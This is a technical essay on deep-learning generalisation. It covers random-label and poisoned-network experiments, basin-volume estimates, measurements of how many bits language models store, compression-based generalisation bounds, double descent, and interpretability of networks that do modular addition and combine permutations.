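Large networks can represent solutions that generalise badly, and gradient descent can find them, so good generalisation needs another explanation. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with a random one. SGD still fitted the training labels perfectly, without any change to its settings. The networks then misclassified about 90 per cent of new images, the error rate of guessing among ten classes. The researchers also replaced the pictures with random pixels, and training began to converge sooner than with real pictures and random labels.

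The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. An architecture that can fit all of them must have a capacity of at least 166,000 bits. If training succeeds on a few randomly chosen labellings, the architecture can very likely fit most of them, though this doesn't prove that it can fit every one.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if training could effectively reach only a small class of simple functions, it would fail to fit random labels. In the experiment, the training error on random labels is nearly zero, so training can also reach complex functions, yet the same method generalises well from the original labels. The result is still compatible with a preference for simple functions, because fitting random labels requires a complex function.

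With random labels there is nothing to learn, so training has no good solution to find instead of a bad one. "Poisoned" networks are a more direct test because they fit the correct training labels. Researchers produce them by adding a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of examples. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* uses one such example in a dispute over whether training is likely to produce deceptive models. The poisoned networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on test data, where guessing gives 50. Networks trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5 per cent. Many of the bad solutions were close to settings that SGD passed through during training.

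Huang and colleagues estimated the volume of the low-loss region, or basin, around each type of solution in networks with a training accuracy above 99.5 per cent. The basins around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around bad ones. The good basins looked only moderately wider in plots of the loss, but a basin's volume scales with the product of its widths in all directions. In a network with a million parameters, a basin that is 2.3 per cent wider in every direction has about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume.

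A good basin could be larger than a bad one and good basins could still make up little of the total volume, because there are so many more bad functions. Ten thousand images in ten classes have 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, nearly all of them bad. A difference in volume of 10,000 orders of magnitude would be just enough to offset that number, if the basins Huang and colleagues measured are typical and their estimates are accurate.

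*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) repeats the comparison on 6,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using additional mislabelled examples as the poison. Poisoned solutions typically had much smaller volumes, and poison equal to about 3 per cent of the original training set was enough to make a noticeable difference. The paper attributes irregular results on CIFAR-10 to low test accuracy and numerical error in the volume estimates.

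### The chance of drawing a trained language model

Scherlis and Belrose asked how likely one would be to draw a trained language model at random. They used Pythia 31M, a transformer with 31 million parameters, and measured the region of settings around the trained one that behave nearly the same. They required the average difference in the predicted probabilities, measured by the KL divergence, to stay below 0.01. The probability of landing in this region when drawing from the distribution that sets the model's initial weights was about

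$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times 10^{8}}}.$$

The denominator is 1 followed by 360 million zeros.

The method starts at the trained parameters, picks a random direction and finds how far it can move before the model's behaviour changes too much. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of the nth power of this distance. With 31 million parameters, a direction that reaches 1 per cent further than another contributes about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much to the average. Nearly all of the volume can therefore lie in directions that a sample of a thousand is unlikely to include. The estimate is correct on average in theory, but any single estimate will almost certainly be millions of orders of magnitude too low.

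To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose sampled more often in directions where the behaviour was likely to change slowly. They identified these directions from the Adam optimiser's records of past gradients, and corrected the average for the uneven sampling. This method is very unlikely to overestimate by a large amount, so a higher estimate is generally more accurate. The correction raised the estimates considerably, but the researchers say it is still unclear how close they are to the true values.

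The estimate for Pythia still seems hard to interpret as a measure of what the model has learned. A probability of one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸) corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter, but storing the whole model at 32 bits per parameter takes less than 1 billion bits. The estimated volume may still be far too low. Training may also have moved weights to values that the initial distribution rarely produces, which lowers the probability without making the model's function more complex. The estimate also covers only one region, so it leaves out equivalent settings elsewhere, such as those with neurons in a different order.

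Another result raises a similar doubt. As Scherlis and Belrose lowered the cutoff, the volume of Pythia's region shrank at the rate expected if every parameter affected the behaviour independently. But estimates of the learning coefficient indicate that trained networks are highly degenerate. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from their stricter criterion or from the initial distribution, which gives little weight to distant settings even in directions that don't affect the behaviour.

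These sources of error also affect the figure from Huang and colleagues, who sampled directions without the correction. An error of millions of orders of magnitude, if it occurred in a network of similar size, could easily hide or create a difference of 10,000. Errors of similar size in both estimates might cancel, but nobody has shown that they do. Scherlis and Belrose did confirm the direction of the difference on an image network with 3.4 million parameters, where the poisoned version had the smaller volume with or without the correction. During training, the poisoned version had the larger volume until about step 30,000, then fell below the ordinary network. At about the same time, the loss on the validation images, which were not used in training, and the loss on the poison examples diverged strongly.

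In the same paper, Scherlis and Belrose distinguish two versions of the volume hypothesis. In the strong version, training selects settings exactly in proportion to their initial probability and their fit to the data. They think this is probably false, because gradient descent settles much faster in steep directions than in flat ones, and the noise in its steps is not uniform. In the weaker version, which they consider more realistic, training reaches each low-loss region in proportion to its volume but doesn't sample evenly within it.

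### The distance to trillion-parameter models

The table compares the sizes of some of the networks in these experiments with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Experiment | Parameters | Kimi K3 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws with seven binary inputs (Valle Pérez and colleagues) | 2,001 | 1.4 billion |
| A million training runs on MNIST (Mingard and colleagues) | about 1.85 million | 1.5 million |
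| Poisoned image network (Scherlis and Belrose) | 3.4 million | 820,000 |
| Pythia 31M (Scherlis and Belrose) | 31 million | 90,000 |

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network can express every function, each function's share should depend mainly on its complexity and hardly at all on the number of parameters. Their network meets this condition, since it can express nearly all functions of seven bits. A language model falls far short of it, because its parameters can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible functions even on contexts of ten tokens. The argument might still apply to a model's answers on a short list of test inputs, which is how the MNIST experiments define a function.

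The comparisons between random drawing and gradient descent also depend on networks reaching zero training error. A language model normally cannot reach zero error, because the same opening words can continue in different ways in its training text, so there is no set of perfectly fitting functions to draw from.

Pythia 31M is the only transformer in the table, and its evidence is a volume estimate with a large and unknown error. Scherlis and Belrose did not compare its training with random draws. That comparison would have been impossible at odds of one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). The experiments also cover only training on fixed data. Developers of current models add reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well. A bias measured with fixed data may differ after that stage, because the attempts the model learns from change as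 its parameters do.

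## Measurements of how much large models store and how far they compress

Researchers can measure how much information training puts into a language model, even though they can't draw a working one at random. This measurement gives a lower limit on the number of usefully different parameter settings. If a model can learn any B bits of data, training must be able to reach about 2^B different functions, one for each possible string of B bits.

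### Storing random text

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. Since no sequence helps to predict another, a model can lower its loss only by memorising them.

Encoding an outcome that has probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A model that has learned nothing gives every token a probability of 1/2,048, so a 64-token sequence takes the full 704 bits. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of ½ each time, the sequence takes only 64 bits, and the other 640 must be in the model. The total saving over the dataset rises as the dataset grows and then levels off, and the highest total is the model's measured storage.

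Models can store an estimated 3.6 bits per parameter. Across 16 designs trained at 16-bit precision, the average was 3.51, with a range from 2.86 to 3.94. The largest had 6.86 million parameters and stored 25.1 million bits, equal to the content of about 35,700 sequences. Training at 32-bit precision raised the average only to 3.83, so nearly all of the extra precision went unused. These figures are lower limits on capacity, because gradient descent may miss parameter settings that would store more.

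### Storing facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They generated biographies of fictional people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. These details amount to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. They used a model's predictions of the names and details to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, not counting any for the wording of the sentences.

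The GPT-2-style models, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs about 260 million parameters to store the facts about ten million people, which amount to about 516 million bits including names. The models could also use most of these facts, since after further training on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half.

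The figure is lower partly because only the facts in the biographies count towards it, but the model also has to learn the sentence patterns. Random tokens have no patterns to learn. The figure also depends on repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li presented each fact 1,000 times, and with only 100 presentations the figure fell to about 1 bit. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time, so each sequence in a set of 35,700 came up about 57,000 times.

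Other tasks give different figures. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on a random table that assigns a number from 1 to 512 to each pair of numbers in that range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports how much information transformers can store about random labels.

| What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Random tokens, 16-bit training (Morris and colleagues) | 3.5 |
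| Random table of numbers (*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*) | 2.9 |
| Biographies, 1,000 presentations (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 |
| Biographies, 100 presentations (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 to 0.83 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which proposes to estimate the size of closed models from the facts they store, cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Two of the five results are below that range. Even within it, the estimated size of a model that stores a given set of facts can vary by a factor of two.

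All of these figures exclude general rules. A model that has learned to add can work out sums that weren't in its training data, and Morris and colleagues count this ability as generalisation, not memorisation. The figures therefore don't measure how much of a model's storage holds procedures.

Evidence suggests that mixture-of-experts models can store facts almost as well as dense ones. Allen-Zhu and Li built models with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8 per cent of their parameters for each token. The dense models stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter, or 1.5 times as much when training presented each fact 100 times. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, Kimi K2 could hold 1.6 trillion bits, or 200 gigabytes.

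That extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments. Kimi K2 is about 2,000 times as large as the largest GPT-2-style model tested, and it uses only 3 per cent of its parameters per token. Its SwiGLU feed-forward networks may also store less. With 100 presentations, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as models with gated networks of this type, although with 1,000 the difference almost disappeared.

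Real training text also contains a lot of material that isn't worth storing. When seven-eighths of the training tokens described people who were rarely mentioned again, the amount of useful knowledge stored after 100 presentations fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token at the start of every useful passage reduced the drop to a factor of two.

### Rounding and removing parameters

Quantisation rounds each parameter to one of 256 levels at 8 bits or 16 at 4 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li applied it to models they had trained at 16 bits until the models could store no more facts. Rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect on how much the models stored, while rounding to 4 bits reduced the stored knowledge from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

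Storing a trillion parameters at 8 bits each instead of 16 reduces the number of possible settings from 2 to the power of 16 trillion to 2 to the power of 8 trillion. If the stored facts survive, at least half of the bits in a 16-bit setting make no useful difference to them. The storage experiments give a lower limit of roughly 1.5 trillion bits for a mixture-of-experts model of this size. On this evidence, the number of usefully different settings is between 2 to the power of 1.5 trillion, which has about 450 billion digits, and 2 to the power of 8 trillion.

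Models trained on ordinary text tolerate 4-bit weights better. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) rounded Pythia models to 4 bits with GPTQ, the method Allen-Zhu and Li used. The loss rose by a fraction of a nat per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), compared with a typical training loss of about 2 nats. The increase was smaller for larger models, but they excluded the 12-billion-parameter model because it did not quantise properly.

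The two results are compatible. Finzi and colleagues measured the average loss over all tokens, and most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on a rare fact. Their models may also have had spare capacity, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li deliberately filled theirs.

Finzi and colleagues describe 3 to 4 bits per parameter as a reasonable compromise between size and performance, and cite work that reached 1.58 bits, which allows three possible values per parameter. Some developers already release trillion-parameter models at low precision. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 in an 8-bit format and later released Kimi K2 Thinking with its experts at 4 bits. It trained the later model to work with the rounding, which Allen-Zhu and Li suggest may be necessary for good 4-bit models.

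Pruning removes parameters altogether. Allen-Zhu and Li tried a crude form of it by deleting the last layer of nearly full models. The share of facts lost could be much larger than the layer's share of the model, which suggests that the facts are spread over several layers. This test is weak evidence about how many parameters a model could do without, because they published no figures for it and deleting a whole layer is much harsher than removing selected weights.

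### An error bound from counting

A count of possible models can also limit how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. Suppose there are N hypotheses, or candidate models, and n independent training examples, and each prediction is either right or wrong. For one hypothesis chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr[\text{test error} - \text{training error} \ge t] \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

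Training chooses a hypothesis because it fits the examples, so the choice may favour one that fits by luck. The guarantee must therefore hold for all N hypotheses at once. The probability that at least one of them has a gap of t or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $N e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{test error} - \text{training error} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

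The two-input neuron described earlier can compute 14 functions. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, its test error exceeds its training error by at most 5.3 percentage points. Counting its 36 settings instead of its 14 functions would raise this bound to 5.7 points.

A trillion parameters at 4 bits have 2 to the power of 4 trillion settings, so ln N is about 2.77 trillion. With 15 trillion tokens as the examples, the limit is

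$$\sqrt{\frac{2.77 \times 10^{12}}{2 \times 15 \times 10^{12}}} \approx 0.30.$$

The δ term is too small to matter. At 16 bits per parameter, the limit would be 0.61. Even with so many settings, the formula seems to guarantee that the model predicts new tokens at most 30 percentage points worse than those in its training data.

This guarantee is misleading because the tokens are not independent. A page about a football match repeats the same names and topic, so its thousandth token adds much less evidence than a random token from another page. Whole documents are closer to independent. If documents average 1,000 tokens, counting documents instead of tokens lowers n to 15 billion and raises the limit to 9.6, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

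The calculation also covers only 4-bit models, so it must use the 4-bit model's training error. A developer who trains at 16 bits and rounds afterwards must measure the error again after rounding. Even a valid bound applies only to new text from the same source as the training text, not to what users later ask the model to do.

### Giving compressible models more weight

The derivation gives every hypothesis an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ, but the shares can be unequal. Suppose each hypothesis h has a weight P(h), chosen before training, and the weights add up to no more than 1. If h may fail with probability δP(h), the same steps give

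$$\text{test error} - \text{training error} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Equal weights of 1/N give the earlier formula. Alternatively, models with short descriptions can be given more weight. If a file of C bits is enough to reproduce h, then h can have a weight of about 2^(−C), and ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, which does not depend on the number of other models. In the example above, a trillion-parameter model that compresses to a trillion bits would have a limit of 0.15 if tokens were independent.

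*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to obtain the first bounds for language models that were better than the score of random guessing. It treated documents as the independent examples, which required extreme compression. Its method, SubLoRA, starts from random weights and trains only a short list of numbers. Fixed random matrices expand this list into changes to the attention layers and the last layer. Anyone with the random seed can recreate the starting weights and the matrices, so the file needs to contain little more than the short list.

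For a compressed GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the bound on the next-token error was 96.41 per cent, while random guessing is wrong 99.99 per cent of the time. The bound on the loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. Compression seriously damaged the model, which often wrote ungrammatical text. Its measured loss on new text was 10.53 bits per token, whereas the same architecture trained normally reached 4.35. The bound on the loss for the normally trained model was 70.76 bits per token, far worse than guessing.

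Lotfi and colleagues also report better bounds for larger models. Their models with 354 million to 849 million parameters had upper bounds on the loss of 11.95 to 12.10 bits, all below that of the smallest model. But the differences are small, and the bounds on the next-token error show no clear trend. The researchers tuned the smallest model much more thoroughly, so the larger ones might have done better with equal tuning.

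*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) uses individual tokens as data points without assuming that they are independent. The method, based on martingale theory, keeps each passage of training text fixed and considers how well the model would do if only the next token were drawn again. Because this gives many more data points, the model needs much less compression. The paper obtains informative bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and writes good text.

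Finzi and colleagues improved the token method by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. When D is the number of training tokens and each of the model's parameters takes b bits, the complexity of the model is essentially

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{\text{parameters}}{D} \times b \ln 2,$$

and the main term of the bound is this number multiplied by ln V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. The earlier method had the square root of the complexity there, which is larger when the complexity is well below 1.

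In one example with 20 tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, the test loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss of about 2 nats. Random guessing would have a loss of about 11 nats. With Kimi K2's parameter count, training token count and vocabulary size, and 4 bits per parameter, the same formula gives a maximum gap of about 3 nats. This assumes that the formula's smaller terms have the same values as in the example, which nobody has checked for a model of that size.

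The bound would be tighter if large models contained less information per parameter than small ones. Finzi and colleagues estimated the information per parameter from the training curve. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, using the current model to compress each token, and both then train their models on that token. The total length of the messages, minus the length they would have with the final model, is an estimate of how much information the model has gained from training.

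For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. If the trend continued to a trillion parameters, it would give about 0.6 trillion bits, or 0.6 bits per parameter. The uncertainty in the fitted exponent could change that figure by a factor of several, and the last step of the estimate isn't a strict proof. *Requential Coding* (2026) later confirmed the trend with a rigorous code. For models trained once on 2 billion tokens, its bounds become tighter as the models grow. Bounds from quantisation are competitive only for small models trained on far more data than usual.

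None of these bounds applies directly to reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the method by taking the pretrained model as given and compressing only the change that reinforcement learning makes to its parameters.

### More parameters than data

Large networks often do well on new data despite having more parameters than training examples, even though statistics courses often warn that such models will overfit, meaning that they fit accidents in the training data and do badly on new data. As a model grows, its test error may first fall, then rise as the model becomes just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then fall again. This pattern is called double descent.

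In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that this behaviour needs no new theory and appears in simple models too. For example, suppose a linear model is fitted to a single data point with d inputs, all equal to 1, and a correct output of 2. With one parameter, the weight must be 2, but with more, infinitely many settings fit. The least-squares method chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each weight is then 2/d and the sum is 4/d, so adding parameters makes the chosen solution smaller and spreads it across more weights.

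Wilson replaces the parameter count with effective dimensionality, which measures how many directions in the parameter space the data constrain. If λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in direction i and α is a chosen constant, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}.$$

With α = 1 and curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01, three parameters have an effective dimensionality of only 1.91. In Wilson's example of an image network, effective dimensionality rises with width until the network can fit the training data, then falls along with the test loss. According to Wilson, they fall because flat regions take up more of the parameter space once many settings fit the data perfectly, so training is more likely to end in one.

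His other example is a polynomial with a penalty that increases with the power of each term. In experiments on three problems, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as 2nd-order and 15th-order polynomials without it, at every training set size. A 150th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty can fit pure noise perfectly and still make reasonable predictions from structured data. So a model flexible enough to overfit can still avoid it if the model is biased toward simple solutions.

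Whether a language model has more parameters than data depends on how the data is counted. Kimi K2 had about 15 training tokens per parameter, but probably far more parameters than documents. Morris and colleagues compared the bits in the data with the bits a model can store, and found that double descent began when the dataset held more bits than the model could store. They suggest that a model that cannot memorise every example has to rely on patterns that examples share. If text carries about 2.9 bits per token, Kimi K2's training data contained about 45 trillion bits, roughly 12 times what the model could store at 3.6 bits per parameter.

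One objection to Wilson's account is that it doesn't explain the preference for simplicity. Nobody adds a penalty to a network comparable to the one a person adds to the polynomial. The error bounds don't explain the preference either, because they take the compressed size as given. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't show why trained models contain so little information, and Wilson calls the stronger preference in larger models an open question. Wilson also co-authored the 2023 paper by Lotfi and colleagues and the paper by Finzi and colleagues, so his argument and some of its main evidence come from the same group.

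Flatness is also an imperfect measure, because rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the curvature of the loss without changing the function the network computes. Wilson accepts that flat solutions therefore don't always generalise better, but argues that flatness and generalisation are still linked because flatter solutions are easier to compress.

The evidence also conflicts on the role of gradient descent. Wilson argues that good generalisation does not require its particular biases, citing the guess-and-check experiments and basin-volume estimates described earlier. But Peleg and Hein found that the benefit of extra width comes from SGD, which counts against his explanation of why larger networks do better.

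## Algorithms found by taking trained networks apart

A model's storage and error rate give little information about the procedure it follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for that procedure in a trained network's weights and intermediate values. Their most complete results come from small networks that do arithmetic. They can train such a network many times from different random starting weights and check whether it learns the same algorithm each time.

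The usual task is modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock, 10 + 3 = 1.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network's published dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 113² = 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay that researchers call grokking.

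By then the network was adding numbers by adding angles. Its input table places the 113 numbers on several circles, each with its own step size. On one circle, adding 1 means turning by 14/113 of a full circle, or 44.6 degrees. Leaving out whole turns, 50 lies at 70.1 degrees and 80 at 328.1 degrees. These angles add up to 398.2 degrees, which is the same direction as 38.2 degrees, the position of 17. This is the correct answer, since 50 + 80 = 130 and 130 − 113 = 17.

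The network works with the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for the sine. The last step gives every candidate answer c a score, which is roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}.$$

Here a and b are the inputs, and k is the frequency of a circle, 14 in the example. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A single circle barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones, because at frequency 14 the wrong answers 9 and 25 score 0.998. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.59.

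Cosines of this form explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, it did no better than guessing, while removing all the others improved its performance slightly. These interventions are better evidence than the circles alone, since a network could contain a pattern without using it.

### The clock and the pizza

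Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this algorithm the Clock. In similar networks that add modulo 59, they found a second algorithm, the Pizza. It also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle, instead of adding their angles.

On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 lie at 30 and 90 degrees, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 60 degrees. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 240 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line, whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values are enough for this, and ReLU neurons compute them easily, whereas the Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs.

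The Pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones give a weak signal. The networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three circles it was 91.4 per cent.

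Both algorithms pick the right answer, but they score the possible answers differently. The Pizza's scores include an extra factor that shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. For the circles in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

The algorithm a network learns depends largely on its attention. Zhong and colleagues combined, in varying proportions, trained attention and fixed attention that gives every token the same weight. Networks with mostly trained attention tended to learn the Clock, while those with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the Pizza, with a sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of trained attention to learn the Clock.

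Most of the networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy passed the test for a circular arrangement of the numbers, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The test was strict, so some of the rejected networks may have been imperfect Clocks or Pizzas. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

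### Two algorithms or one

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) treats the Clock and the Pizza as versions of a single scheme based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits one modular sum into smaller ones. To add 50 and 60 modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, one can add their remainders modulo 7 (1 + 4 = 5) and modulo 13 (11 + 8 = 19, which leaves 6). The answer is 19, the only number below 91 that leaves remainders of 5 and 6.

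A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split like this, but the networks do something similar. A neuron with a given frequency fires for a group of answers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Groups from several circles overlap at the correct answer, which singles it out. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in feed-forward networks and transformers with one to four layers.

McCracken and colleagues also prove that few frequencies are needed. By their formula, six random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 to give the correct answer a lead of at least 0.6 with 90 per cent probability. For a modulus ten thousand times as large, 13 are enough for a lead of at least 1.3. Most of the networks use few frequencies, as the theory predicts. But networks with a single hidden layer and no trained input table learn every available frequency, and the researchers don't know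 why.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the networks thought to use the Clock algorithm don't use it. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons in hundreds of networks, and in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the Clock and the Pizza networks, these inputs formed the flat disc expected from the Pizza algorithm.

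This is good evidence that the two kinds of network start the same way, but it doesn't settle whether they use one algorithm. Zhong and colleagues classified networks mainly by how strongly their final scores depend on the distance between the inputs. On their scale from 0 to 1, where lower values mean stronger dependence, the Pizza network had 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find some dependence on distance in Clock networks too, so the difference is one of degree, and whether it amounts to a second algorithm depends partly on how "algorithm" is defined.

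*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the details vary between runs. The researchers trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. In every run, each neuron settled on one of the 11 available frequencies. The frequencies compete within each neuron, and the random starting weights determine which one wins. Different random starts therefore changed which neuron got which frequency, but not the general pattern.

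### A dispute over permutations

A similar dispute concerns networks that combine permutations, or rearrangements. Five objects have 120 permutations, and performing two in a row always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. The network receives two permutations and has to output that single equivalent.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, conclude that these networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Permutations of five objects have several representations. The network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely used two, one with 4 × 4 matrices and one with single numbers that show whether a permutation is even or odd. When they removed the 4 × 4 product matrices from the hidden layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55,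 which is worse than random guessing.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the same experiment and found a different algorithm, which sorts permutations into sets called cosets. For example, one coset contains every permutation that moves object 1 to place 5. The combined permutation does this if the first permutation moves object 1 to the place from which the second moves an object to place 5. A neuron tests whether these two places match by adding a value for each. The five possible places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one permutation and the opposite values for the other, so the sum is zero exactly when the places match. The results for all 25 combinations of object and place identify the combined permutation.

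The two accounts are hard to separate because they overlap mathematically. Apart from a constant, the 25 yes-or-no facts about objects and places can be combined to give every entry of the 4 × 4 matrices, and vice versa. Finding this information in a network's weights is therefore compatible with both accounts. Stander and colleagues also observed that almost every neuron's input takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset. This is more telling because the coset account predicts it, while matrix multiplication doesn't require it. McCracken and colleagues side with the coset account, which fits their own scheme.

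Even on the matrix account, when Chughtai and colleagues trained the network on permutations of five objects from 50 random starts, the number and choice of representations differed between runs. They also trained networks on seven mathematical groups, with four random starts for each. They conclude that networks learn the same general method but implement it with different circuits. Transformers consistently used fewer representations than simpler feed-forward networks, despite having more parameters.

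### Several explanations for one network

Several explanations can also fit the same network equally well. In the earlier XOR network with an OR neuron and an AND neuron in the middle, the output neuron fires when OR is on and AND is off. Saying that it fires when the two disagree fits just as well, because no input ever turns AND on and OR off. To tell these descriptions apart, a researcher would have to force the middle neurons into that combination. The output neuron would stay off, which would show that the second description is wrong.

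In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such ambiguities. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations. The ambiguity remained when they tested explanations by changing the network's internal values. Several algorithms correctly predicted the effects, and a single algorithm could match different sets of internal values in the same network.

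One reply is that an explanation may not need to be unique. If two explanations predict the same results for every intervention that matters, a user can rely on either. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that tests explanations against several complementary criteria, which should rule some out. The tiny networks may exaggerate the problem, because a function of a few bits has few input patterns to test an explanation on. However, there are 14,400 input pairs for permutations of five objects, and researchers still disagreed about the algorithm.

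The ambiguity is a more serious problem for counting algorithms, because if several algorithms fit one network, the number that a set of networks implements is not well defined, even if every parameter is known.

### When two procedures count as one

Computer scientists have proposed both strict and loose definitions of "the same algorithm". *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) requires equivalent algorithms to have the same states, initial states and vocabulary, and to behave alike in every situation. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) compares the traces that programs leave as they run. By its definition, two differently written programs that return a true-or-false value unchanged express the same algorithm.

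McCracken and colleagues defend a loose standard with the example of breadth-first search, which explores a network of linked points by visiting all the neighbours of a point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. One program might store its points in a queue and another in a linked list. Their compiled code can differ considerably, but programmers call both breadth-first search.

The table applies several standards to transformers that, like Nanda and colleagues', have 512 hidden neurons and add modulo 113. It assumes that a network uses five of the 56 available frequencies.

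| What has to match | Number of different algorithms |
|---|---|
| The answer to every sum | 1 |
| The general scheme of McCracken and colleagues | 1 among the networks that follow it |
| The way of combining the two inputs | 2, if the Clock and the Pizza count separately |
| The choice of five frequencies as well | 3,819,816 for each way of combining the inputs |
| Every parameter | More than 10¹¹⁶⁶ for each trained network, from reordering its neurons alone |

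Few people would call a reordering of neurons a new algorithm. Changing the frequencies is a harder case, because it changes every intermediate value but not the method. Blass and colleagues doubt that any precise rule can settle such cases.

### Larger networks and program synthesis

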